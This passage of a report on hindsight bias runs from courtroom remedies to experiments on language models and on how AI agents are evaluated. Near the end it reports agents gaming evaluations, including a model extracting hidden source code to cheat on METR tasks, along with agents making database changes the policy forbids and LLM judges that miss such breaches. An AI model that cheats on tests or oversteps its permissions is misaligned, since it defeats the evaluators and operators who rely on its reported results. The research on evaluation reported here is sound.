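The technique also reduced bias in a 1994 study by Lowe and Reckers, in which mock jurors ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes in a case about an auditor. Conklin considers this largely irrelevant to real trials because a court is unlikely to let a lawyer give jurors a written exercise, but a judge might be able to give them one. Some civil juries already answer written questions on a verdict form. A judge could use the form to ask jurors in the drawbridge case for two ways the winter might have ended without a flood before asking whether the city was careless. This would need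 its own test, because a jury fills in one form together, while participants in the experiments worked alone.

Gordon suggests another written exercise, based on a method for improving forecasts. Jurors would start with the results of many similar cases and then adjust for the facts of this one. For example, before deciding whether a doctor should have kept a patient with chest pain in the hospital, jurors would learn how many of every thousand patients with the same symptoms and test results died after going home. Researchers had not tested this exercise against hindsight when Gordon wrote, but the expert's 5% estimate in the strawberry farmer experiment was similar and weakened the outcome's effect on findings of negligence. However, lawyers would argue about which patients count as similar, and a juror who knows that this patient died may prefer a group with a high death rate.

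### Asking judges who else could have been harmed

*The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Jennings and colleagues, 1997) reports an experiment in which 157 state trial court judges evaluated an auditor's work. Judges who knew about a bad outcome rated the auditor more harshly than judges who knew of no outcome. The researchers tried two remedies. Listing alternative outcomes, which no other experiment has tried on judges, did not help. The other remedy brought the ratings back to essentially the level given by judges who knew of no outcome.

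Researchers gave judges a case in which a company had bought another business and sued the auditor for failing to predict that business's poor prospects. In the remedy that Gordon identifies as successful, the researchers asked the judges to list everyone who would have been harmed if the auditor had made the opposite assessment and been wrong. If an auditor wrongly predicts that a healthy business will fail, for example, its lenders might withdraw and its employees might lose their jobs.

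The list shows judges that a more cautious decision would also have harmed people. The other remedy asked judges for ways the auditor's actual decision could have turned out better, and these harmless possibilities may not have been vivid enough to offset a real loss. Anderson and his colleagues suspected that judges are used to reasoning after the fact and may be unwilling to consider hypothetical alternatives. But the successful remedy also required judges to consider something that hadn't happened, so this unwillingness can't be the whole explanation.

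The judges didn't estimate probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the list made the loss seem less predictable or only made the auditor's choice seem more defensible. A court could accept either improvement in a case like this one. The list would be more worrying if it also helped careless auditors, since almost any bad decision has an alternative that could have hurt someone. Testing the same list on a clearly careless audit would show whether it does.

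The method should suit decisions in which a mistake in either direction hurts other people. A psychiatrist who releases a patient may endanger the public, while one who keeps a harmless patient locked up harms the patient. The method suits the warehouse drain case less well, because only the owner loses if she pays $100 for an unnecessary cleaning.

Judges don't receive instructions like those they give juries. Gordon suggests that the law could require judges' written decisions to list the alternatives they considered, but points out that this differs from how researchers tested the technique. A judge could write the list after reaching a decision, when it would no longer help.

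### The defense lawyer's closing argument

A defense lawyer can argue against hindsight without any change in court rules. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, showed mock jurors one of three videotapes of the closing arguments in a commercial lawsuit. One presented the case in foresight and another in hindsight. The third also presented it in hindsight, but the defense argued against judging that way. This argument reduced the bias. The study appears to be the experiment Peters described, in which a lawyer's warning cut findings of negligence from 57% to 37%. If so, the argument removed about 70% of the gap between hindsight and foresight.

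According to Pitera (2006), a litigation consultant who seems to be describing the same research, the defense offered a plausible alternative to what happened and pointed out unforeseeable information that became available only afterward. It also repeatedly asked jurors to focus on the time before the outcome and cautioned them against "Monday-morning quarterbacking", an American phrase for criticizing a football team's decisions the day after the game. Pitera recommends using these themes from jury selection onward. Her company sells such advice to lawyers, so she has a commercial interest in the result.

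Similar appeals had little effect on the drawbridge jurors, but the commercial jurors were also given a specific alternative, which is consistent with the results on written reasons. 271 Patent Blog (2006) reports that the defense also told the commercial jurors that the plaintiff *wanted* them to be Monday-morning quarterbacks. That could make jurors resist the plaintiff as well as the bias. The blog also reports that the argument failed when researchers tested it on whether an invention was obvious.

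A persuasive closing argument might help any defendant, so fewer findings of negligence don't prove that jurors judged the risk more accurately. Researchers could test for this by giving the same argument to jurors who don't know the outcome. If those jurors also became more favorable to the defense, ordinary persuasion would explain some of the drop in negligence findings. In a real trial, the plaintiff's lawyer could also prepare a reply once the argument became familiar.

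### Splitting the trial

Wexler and Schopp proposed in 1989 that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that Wexler and Schopp were concerned about psychiatrists sued for releasing patients who later became violent. Under the proposal, jurors would first hear what the psychiatrist knew and did, and decide whether the release was careless. If they decided it was, a second part of the trial would deal with the violence and the damages.

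American courts often try fault and damages separately, but jurors normally know about the accident from the start. Kamin and Rachlinski wrote that splitting a trial to hide the outcome was unprecedented. Defendants tend to win more often in ordinary split trials, but this is weak evidence for Wexler and Schopp's proposal. A jury that hasn't yet heard about the plaintiff's pain and medical bills may be less sympathetic for reasons unrelated to hindsight. Courts also choose which trials to split, so the cases may differ to begin with. Experiments avoid this selection problem, but Conklin describes the results of studies on whether splitting reduces hindsight bias as mixed.

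Even if nobody told jurors the outcome, they could guess that somebody was hurt, since people rarely sue over a decision that harmed nobody. They could also guess the kind of harm from the accusation. For example, jurors deciding whether a psychiatrist was careless to release a patient will probably guess that the patient attacked someone. If the plaintiff has to testify about the events, jurors may see a wheelchair or a neck brace. They might even blame the defendant for an injury that had another cause.

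Partial secrecy may still be useful. Gordon cites some evidence that knowing only that something went wrong produces less bias than knowing the details. The law professors Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler suggested hiding the defendant's choice as well as the outcome. Suppose a doctor could either operate or wait, and both options were dangerous. Jurors would hear about both and decide which were reasonable, without learning which one the doctor chose. They could guess that the patient was harmed but not which choice had led to the harm. Gordon thinks few cases are this simple, because jurors may need to know whether the doctor overlooked a better option, and whoever listed the options would do so in hindsight.

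Splitting the decision might work better for patents. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, Mandel recommends splitting the patent office's decision about whether an invention is obvious. He calls this and his earlier proposal for jury trials the only known means of eliminating the effect of hindsight. An examiner could, for example, study the problem and the existing technology before seeing the invention. The examiner would know that somebody claimed to have found a solution, but not what it was.

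To keep the outcome from the person who decides a negligence case, someone else in the trial has to know it. A judge can do this for a jury, but most countries rarely use juries in civil cases, so they would need two judges. Witnesses might also have to testify twice. The plaintiff's lawyers would have an incentive to hint at the injury, and lawyers on both sides would still choose and present the evidence knowing the outcome.

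### Blinding the expert

It should be easier to keep the outcome from an expert witness than from a jury, because an expert can work from a file that ends before the injury. Experts need this safeguard, since anesthesiologists judged the same care differently when the injury was permanent. A lawyer's blog post, *Hindsight Bias*, quotes a claim that the bias is "inevitable" when an expert knows about a bad outcome. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, but a court usually can't tell which experts have avoided the bias.

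An expert hired for a lawsuit will assume that something went wrong. Gordon proposes a procedure modeled on the police lineup. The expert would review several files and say which, if any, showed careless treatment. One file would describe the defendant's case, and the others would describe difficult cases in which the doctors had acted properly.

Suppose an expert is so sure that someone was careless that he finds fault with any file he is shown. If he sees only the defendant's file, his criticism is not evidence of whether the defendant was careless. Now suppose he sees six files, including the defendant's, and picks the one that looks worst. If the defendant was careful and all six look equally good, the expert has a one in six chance (about 17%) of picking the defendant's. If the defendant was careless, the expert might pick that file 80% of the time. He is then nearly five times as likely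 to pick the defendant's file if the defendant was careless, so his choice is useful evidence.

These numbers are invented, and Gordon presents the lineup as an untested proposal. It would work best with court-appointed experts, since an expert hired by one side might learn the outcome from the lawyers. Each specialty would need a stock of realistic comparison files showing treatment that experts agree was acceptable. If those files showed obviously excellent care, a reasonable decision by the defendant could look bad beside them. Whoever prepared the defendant's file would also know the outcome, and might include a minor symptom that nobody would have mentioned if the patient had recovered.

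### Reconstructing what a doctor could have detected

Reviewers who can't avoid knowing the outcome can still try to examine the case in the order events happened. Pătru, Comănescu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for doing this in lawsuits over pregnancy, birth and gynecological care in *Beyond Individual Fault*. Reviewers first establish what information the doctor had, how uncertain it was and what the realistic alternatives were. They also consider professional standards, the patient's wishes, communication, records and the hospital's resources. They examine the harm only after this, along with whether the doctor departed from the standard, whether that caused the harm and who was responsible.

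The procedure separates what was wrong with the patient from what a doctor could reasonably have detected at the time. An abnormality that is obvious in a newborn may have been impossible to see on an earlier scan. Pătru and colleagues cite a study of 73 claims over abnormalities that ultrasound scans in pregnancy had failed to identify. Turkey's Council of Forensic Medicine found malpractice in only four of them.

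Nobody has yet shown that the framework developed by Pătru and colleagues reduces hindsight bias. They say it isn't a validated instrument or a legal test. They based it on published research and Romanian legal sources, and illustrated it with four Romanian court cases they chose themselves. No independent reviewers applied it, so it is unclear whether two people using it on the same case would agree.

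A careful reconstruction may not be enough. Gordon cites a 1981 experiment in which a longer description of an event produced more hindsight bias than a short one, perhaps because it gave people more material for explaining the outcome. Reviewers who know that a baby was injured could work through every step in the right order and still give too much weight to one ambiguous heart tracing. Researchers could test the framework by giving reviewers records that are identical except for whether the baby is healthy or injured at the end, and having only half the reviewers use the framework. If it works, the outcome should affect those reviewers' judgments less.

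## Experiments on AI models that judge or learn from known outcomes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so information about an outcome may affect their judgments much as it affects people's. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same stories they gave to human participants.

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated two of Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments on four models, running each experiment 100 times per model. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the first experiment, a model estimated the risk, learned one ending and then judged the person in the story. In the second, it read both endings and judged both versions.

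The table gives the difference between the bad and neutral endings in standard deviations. For GPT-4 and Llama 2, Almeida and colleagues mostly report ranges that cover several measures.

| | One ending: negligence | Blame | Punishment | Both endings: negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5.77 | 4.47 | 2.86 | 1.73 | 6.37 | 5.62 |
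| GPT-4 | 1.43–5.97 | 1.43–5.97 | 1.43–5.97 | Not significant | Significant | Significant |
| Llama 2 | 1.43–5.97 | 1.43–5.97 | 1.43–5.97 | 3.32–6.01 | 3.32–6.01 | 3.32–6.01 |
| Gemini Pro | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini Pro gave fewer than 30 valid answers in each experiment, so its results are weak evidence. Still, learning of the bad outcome raised its estimate of the risk by 3 standard deviations in the first experiment.

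The models' effect sizes look very large partly because their answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the answers averaged 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. A one-point gap on a seven-point scale would therefore be 1.14 standard deviations for a typical model and 0.62 for people. A hundred answers from one model are also more like one juror answering a hundred times than like a hundred jurors. The figures show that these models reacted to the outcome very consistently, but not that Claude 2.1 was twelve times as biased as a person.

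When GPT-4 saw both endings, it put the risk at 50% for both in all 99 valid trials and no longer rated the unlucky person as significantly more negligent. It still assigned that person more blame and punishment, as people did. Llama 2, by contrast, showed larger effects on most measures when it saw both endings. Its estimates in the first experiment also differed between the two groups before either group had learned the ending, which is a reason to be wary of its results.

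### Newer models asked for an earlier probability

Some 2026 models did not overestimate how likely known outcomes had been in a simpler test. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate sessions, it was told that one of them had happened and estimated what it would have predicted from the situation alone.

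Jhang told GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcome and explicitly instructed them to set it aside when estimating its probability. On average, all four gave the outcome a slightly lower probability than they had without knowing it. When Fischhoff gave students a similar task, they still rated the reported ending 9.2 points too high.

Without that instruction, the estimates were 3.93 points higher for Sonnet and 0.85 points higher for Gemini's high setting. Gemini's average would still have been below its foresight estimate, so the outcome did not produce ordinary hindsight bias there. The models may have overcorrected or seen these public test items in training, but Jhang doesn't identify the cause. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, since it could clear a careless defendant.

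The result also depends on how the researcher asks for estimates. When Jhang requested five weighted estimates instead of one, the shift for Gemini's high setting rose by 4.53 points.

Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied models that read medical timelines in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), when the models saw the complete timeline, their judgments shifted in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Some such shift can be sensible, because a later test result may reveal which illness the patient had all along.

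### Lessons written after bad luck

Known outcomes can also affect an AI agent's later decisions. Many agents write a lesson after each run and read it before later runs. ReasoningBank, one such published system, gives the model different instructions after a success than after a failure. If a good decision fails by chance, the lesson may lead the agent to avoid that decision in the future.

Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same but differed in reliability. In one task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, too small a drop to justify switching. Nakayashiki chose the numbers in every task so that the better tool would stay clearly better after any single result.

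The experiment had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a temporary failure.
2. A model read the run and wrote a lesson from it, using ReasoningBank's instructions with small changes.
3. A fresh session of the same model read the full log of past runs, the result of the previous run and one saved note, then chose a tool for the next run.

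The note could be the lesson from that run, a lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or an instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the plan before the main experiment, which tested 11 models and produced 90,084 valid answers.

Models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading a lesson written from a chance failure of the better tool. They did so in only 0.4% of cases after reading an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. The log was the same in all three conditions and still favored the better tool.

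The lesson had this effect only when models also read that the tool had failed. When they read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool 0.2% of the time. But no model read a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the experiment can't show whether the advice changed the choice or whether reading about the failure twice was enough.

### When switching tools is an error

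In half the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. After adjusting for how the models reacted to an irrelevant note, the lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those tasks and 18.1 points in the others. Most of the overall effect therefore came from tasks where it was reasonable to suspect that the better tool had developed a fault.

Switching in those tasks goes against the long-run record but isn't clearly wrong. In tasks where the log ruled out a continuing fault, switching was a mistake, and the lesson still caused some switching. The two halves contained different tasks, so comparing them doesn't prove that stating independence reduced the effect.

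The models also didn't know that the lesson rested on the one failure they had already read about. They knew only that it came from earlier runs of the task, so they could have taken it as a sign of further experience missing from the log. A juror makes a similar mistake by treating an expert's criticism as independent evidence when the expert would not have made it without knowing about the injury.

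### Good luck and bad luck

Lucky successes had almost no effect on which tool the models chose. When the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases after reading the lesson and 0.3% after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson's estimated effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5), which rules out a large average effect in these tasks. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks after reading such a lesson and in none after the irrelevant note.

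ReasoningBank's instructions may explain some of the difference. After a failure, the model is instructed to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong. When the worse tool succeeds, however, the log contains reasons not to repeat the choice. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for its choice only when it chose the better tool.

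All of these models could check the lesson against a long, reliable log. An agent with only its own notes might learn much more from a lucky success, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Differences between models

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the comparisons used to measure the effect of bad luck. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects (4.7 and 3.1 percentage points) that did not pass the stricter of two statistical tests. The other six models showed a clear effect.

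The table shows how often those six models chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns show the results when Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing the lesson.

| Model | Ordinary lesson | Irrelevant note | Same instructions after success and failure | Added advice to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
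| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so a bad score could come from a poor lesson or from following a harmless one too literally. Three of the printed examples suggest overly literal reading. In each, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model applied it to its first choice of tool in the next run. Nakayashiki didn't count how many lessons were like this.

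Whether a lesson mentioned the worse tool was a poor predictor of whether the lesson affected the model's choices. Claude Opus 5.5 named that tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures and was never misled. It wrote in one lesson that an occasional failure "does not show the selection was wrong." Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in these lessons, but they still changed its choices.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 almost completely ignored the note that told them, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool, but lessons they had written themselves still influenced them. A security test that only plants bad instructions in an agent's memory would therefore have missed this influence.

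### Telling the model to judge the decision

The added advice in the table is three sentences long. The model is told to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if it was unsound. It is also told that one outcome is not by itself evidence either way. The advice is close to the legal test for breach. It lowered the average rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5% and clearly helped three of the six affected models.

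Using the same instructions after successes and failures worked better on average and clearly helped five of the six models. Neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The shared instructions also invited the model to say nothing needed to change, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that invitation from that of the neutral wording.

Every failure in the study was uninformative, so a model that learned nothing from any failure would have scored perfectly. But real tools sometimes break, and, as with the city's flood records, one more failure is better evidence about a new tool with three runs than about one with 240. A fair test of either remedy would include tools that had stopped working and check that agents still abandoned them.

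The study covers one lesson that a model reads once, in invented two-option tasks, and nobody has repeated the study. Nakayashiki used Claude Opus 5.5 for most of the design, analysis and writing, and other language models reviewed the work. Claude models were also among those tested, so an outside human review would be valuable. It should be fairly easy, because the scoring rule was fixed in advance and the records are public.

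### Asking again without the outcome

A researcher can ask the same model to judge the same conduct in two separate sessions, one that mentions the outcome, such as a flood, and one that leaves it out. Comparing the two answers shows how much the outcome changed the model's judgment of that case. People can't forget an outcome on request, so experiments with them can only compare different groups, or the same people before and after they learn the result.

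In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this idea on other kinds of information. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They measured the difference in log odds, a scale on which one unit multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

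Mentioning race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answers an average of 3.85 units from those it gave without these details. Telling it to ignore them increased the gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These two instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from those the model gave without the details. Showing the model a version without the details and asking it to forget the original still left a gap of 7.25. The Qwen model showed a similar pattern.

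The researchers then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details. The models usually adopted that answer, which brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than any instruction had.

The models didn't always adopt the blind copy's answer, however. In a second experiment, they decided disputes between a user and another person. GPT-4.1 followed the blind copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it sided with the other person. Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing favoritism. A court or company that wanted a blind judgment could avoid the problem by using the blind copy's answer without passing it back to the model that has more information.

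Christian and Mazor didn't test known outcomes. When the models in their study prepared the blind version themselves, they sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. A known outcome can be harder to remove than a person's race, because deleting "the river flooded" from a case file isn't enough if the file also mentions a ruined bakery or a lawsuit. The person or program preparing the file has the same difficulty as someone preparing a blind file for an expert witness, and must also keep the facts that the defendant knew at the time.

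### When the model already knows what happened

A model can know the outcome from its training even when the file omits it. For example, a model given only the documents that Citigroup's directors had in 2007 could still know that the housing market collapsed.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured this problem in 15 models using monthly US economic data from 2005 to 2026. Each month's file contained only figures published by then. The models made predictions from the data with the date shown, hidden, or replaced with a false one. Jia compared how often they made pessimistic predictions for 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, and for 36 calm months.

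Adding the date significantly widened the gap between crisis and calm months in all six models from the 2026 generation and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. It should have made little difference to a model that relied only on the data. When Jia moved the dates by five and a half years, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. The models seem to have used general knowledge of the period, without necessarily knowing the exact result.

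Hiding the date helps, but Jia notes that it doesn't remove the knowledge from the model. A model may still recognize the period from the figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the correct year about 20% of the time with the date hidden. For GPT-5.4-mini, other details that pointed to the period had a larger effect than the date, so deleting dates alone would have left most of the problem.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *ExAnte* that models often use later knowledge even when a prompt sets an explicit cutoff date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method for searching a model's stated reasons for claims that depend on later knowledge and weighing how much each one affected the prediction. This method could catch a reference to the 2008 crash in a prediction with an earlier cutoff, but it would miss later knowledge that influenced the prediction without appearing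 in the stated reasons.

The safest course is to use events that happened after the model's training data ended and to switch off web search. But the date when the training data ended is itself uncertain. Jia estimated when the knowledge of outcomes ran out for each of 12 models, and the dates differed by up to 22 months. Most estimates were earlier than the companies' published dates, by up to eight months, but one was a month later.

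Jia's models made economic predictions, so the size of the effect on judgments of negligence is unknown. The effect should matter most for famous events. Training data is unlikely to include an unreported flood from a blocked warehouse drain or the record of a run that an AI agent finished yesterday. In such cases, leaving out the outcome could keep a model from knowing it, provided the earlier steps don't reveal it.

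## Scoring AI agents by results or by the steps they took

Most tests of AI agents use outcome-based evaluation, which scores a run by its final result. A coding agent passes if its program works, and a customer-service agent passes if the right customer gets the right refund. Process evaluation instead scores each step by what the agent knew and was permitted to do at the time. It relies on the agent trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's steps, tool outputs and final result.

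Scoring AI agents by results can go wrong in two ways. Chance can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed, and an agent can break a rule without changing the result. More testing corrects for chance but may never reveal that the agent broke a rule.

### Luck averages out, but hidden breaches don't

Suppose an agent can choose between two tools that cost the same. One works 90% of the time and the other 60%. An evaluator who scores a single run by its result will mark the better choice wrong 10% of the time and the worse choice right 60% of the time. In *Lessons from Luck*, one such unlucky failure misled several models.

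The evaluator can fix this by running each tool more times, without looking at any steps. With ten runs each, the worse tool scores higher only about 3% of the time, and with fifty it almost never does.

Suppose a company requires its agent to check that a customer is eligible before paying a refund. The agent skips the check, but the customer happens to be eligible and gets the correct amount. If an evaluator repeats this task a thousand times and scores only the result, every run counts as a success even though the agent broke the rule each time.

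Other tasks might expose the problem. If one customer in twenty is ineligible, an agent that never checks eligibility will refund those customers too and score 95%. The evaluator would still have to read the steps to find out why the other 5% failed. Some breaches, such as reading a customer's private messages before issuing a correct refund, don't affect the result in any task.

### Planted mistakes at a support desk

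Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested whether LLM judges, language models that grade other systems' work, can detect hidden breaches. A script handled cases at a simulated support desk and always followed the procedure. It verified the customer, looked up the order, read the policy, checked eligibility, and then paid the refund or passed the case to a person. A program copied these correct runs and planted one mistake in each copy. Mohammadi therefore knew which runs were faulty without needing human reviewers, whose judgments were a weak point in the malpractice studies.

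Of the 400 runs, 100 were correct, and each of six mistakes appeared in 50 of the others. Four mistakes left the reply to the customer unchanged: looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, looking up the policy for an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. In the other two, the agent stopped early or added an invented promise to its reply.

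The same model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged the runs in two ways. In one, it read only the customer's request and the final reply. In the other, it read every step and had instructions to check each one. The table shows how many runs it flagged as faulty.

| Runs | Reading only the reply | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake that left the reply unchanged (200) | 109 | 200 |
| Stopped early (50) | 50 | 48 |
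| Invented promise (50) | 25 | 9 |
| No mistake (100) | 33 | 0 |

The reply-only judge detected none of the hidden mistakes, because the text it read was identical to the text from the correct runs. It still flagged more than half of the faulty runs, because it flagged certain replies whether or not anything was wrong, including 13 of the 17 correct full-price refunds. Two of the hidden mistakes occurred only in refund cases, so it flagged faulty runs more often than correct ones overall. The difference disappeared when Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from.

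A test of a judge therefore needs the same runs with and without the mistake, just as the experiments on jurors needed the same case with and without the accident. Otherwise, a judge can score well by flagging everything. A smaller model in the same study caught 99% of the mistakes, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its flags were useless for telling which runs contained a mistake.

The step-checking judge did much better, but 100 correct runs are too few to show that it rarely raises false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

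The step-by-step judge also rarely checked the reply. Eight of the nine invented promises it caught used the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. It caught the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record didn't mention a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and approved the run. The reply-only judge flagged more of the promises, but it would have flagged most of those replies even without the promises.

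Both the evidence and the instructions affected how many mistakes the model flagged. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, it flagged 138 of the 200 hidden mistakes. It caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or made without an eligibility check, but missed most of the runs in which the agent hadn't read the policy.

Mohammadi also examined real mistakes, rather than planted ones, by having the model run the support desk itself 60 times. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty runs, all of which had stopped early, and the step-checking judge flagged only six. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that sounded like a resolution. Newer models may do better on all of these measures, but no judge that reads only the reply can detect a mistake that leaves the reply unchanged.

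### Checking what the agent changed

An evaluator can also examine what the agent did to the company's records, which may not match its reply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared several ways of scoring 2,160 runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database with an answer key. Real services usually have no answer key, so companies often ask an LLM judge to read the transcript.

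In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel an airline reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

This judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged the same run twice. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark failed.

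Two people then labeled 120 of the runs without seeing the automatic scores. They found 11 in which the agent had changed the database when it should have refused, and 55 that were fully correct. The judges in the table read the full transcripts, including the tool calls.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
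| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one. It did better on these runs than a much more capable model that had read every step. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change, but only because it became so strict that it also marked most of the good runs as failures.

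Somebody has to specify in advance whether each kind of request should lead to a change, and the rule can't check whether a change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 runs in which the human reviewers faulted the agent's decision about changing data. In 25 of the missed runs, the agent was supposed to make a change but got its content or timing wrong.

Even people found it hard to decide whether an agent had followed the policy. The two reviewers, one of whom was Im, at first agreed on 65% of the runs. Agreement rose to 74% after they decided to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, but that was only modestly better than chance. None of the four automatic evaluators used on the full set matched the reviewers' final labels more often than labeling every run compliant would have.

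Judging compliance by the final state also misses some breaches. Im cites a 2026 study in which Rabinovich and colleagues examined the same airline tasks and found that 8% to 17% of the agents' changes to data violated the policy even when the final database matched the answer key.

### Lucky passes

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, score both the result and the process. Their benchmark has 320 tasks in eight fields, including law, finance and travel. A grading model rates every turn of a run from 0 to 1 on whether the agent pursued the right goal (g), worked efficiently (e), used the information it had found (i) and verified its results (v). The score for the turn is

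g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the process score is the average over all turns. To pass, a run needs at least 0.75 for its result and 0.60 for its process.

Wu and colleagues call a run with a good result and a poor process a "lucky pass". They report that their double threshold filters out 21.2% of lucky passes, but it is unclear from their wording what the 21.2% is a percentage of. In one example, an agent got a perfect score for its result but only 0.38 for its process, because it spent eight turns on irrelevant searches before finding the answer.

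That agent may have been slow rather than lucky. Under the formula, an agent fails with a score of 0.52 if it always pursues the right goal and makes full use of its information, but scores 0.3 for efficiency and never verifies anything. It might still give the right answer every time. Running the agent again is the best way to tell, because a lucky agent should often fail on later attempts.

Which model looks best can also depend on how repeated runs are scored. Wu and colleagues ran each task three times. On tasks without images or video, Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least once on 76.4% of tasks and all three times on 46.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 71.6% and 51.1%. A company that can check each answer and retry might prefer Opus 4.7, while one that needs dependable results might prefer Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also did the grading, although three other grading models gave broadly similar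 scores.

### When the agent cheats

The largest effect of looking at the steps comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

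| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's abilities. Part of the problem is that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so how a few runs are treated can change the estimates a lot.

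An evaluator who reads the steps can find the cheating but still has to decide how to score it. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Excluding these runs removes most of the information about long tasks. If the evaluator instead wants to know whether the model stays within limits, cheating is a violation regardless of how capable the model is.

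Cheating rates differ greatly between models, so scores based on results alone may overstate some models' performance much more than others'. On CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In different tests by the security company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The gap between the two figures for Opus 5.5 suggests that these rates depend heavily on the tests.

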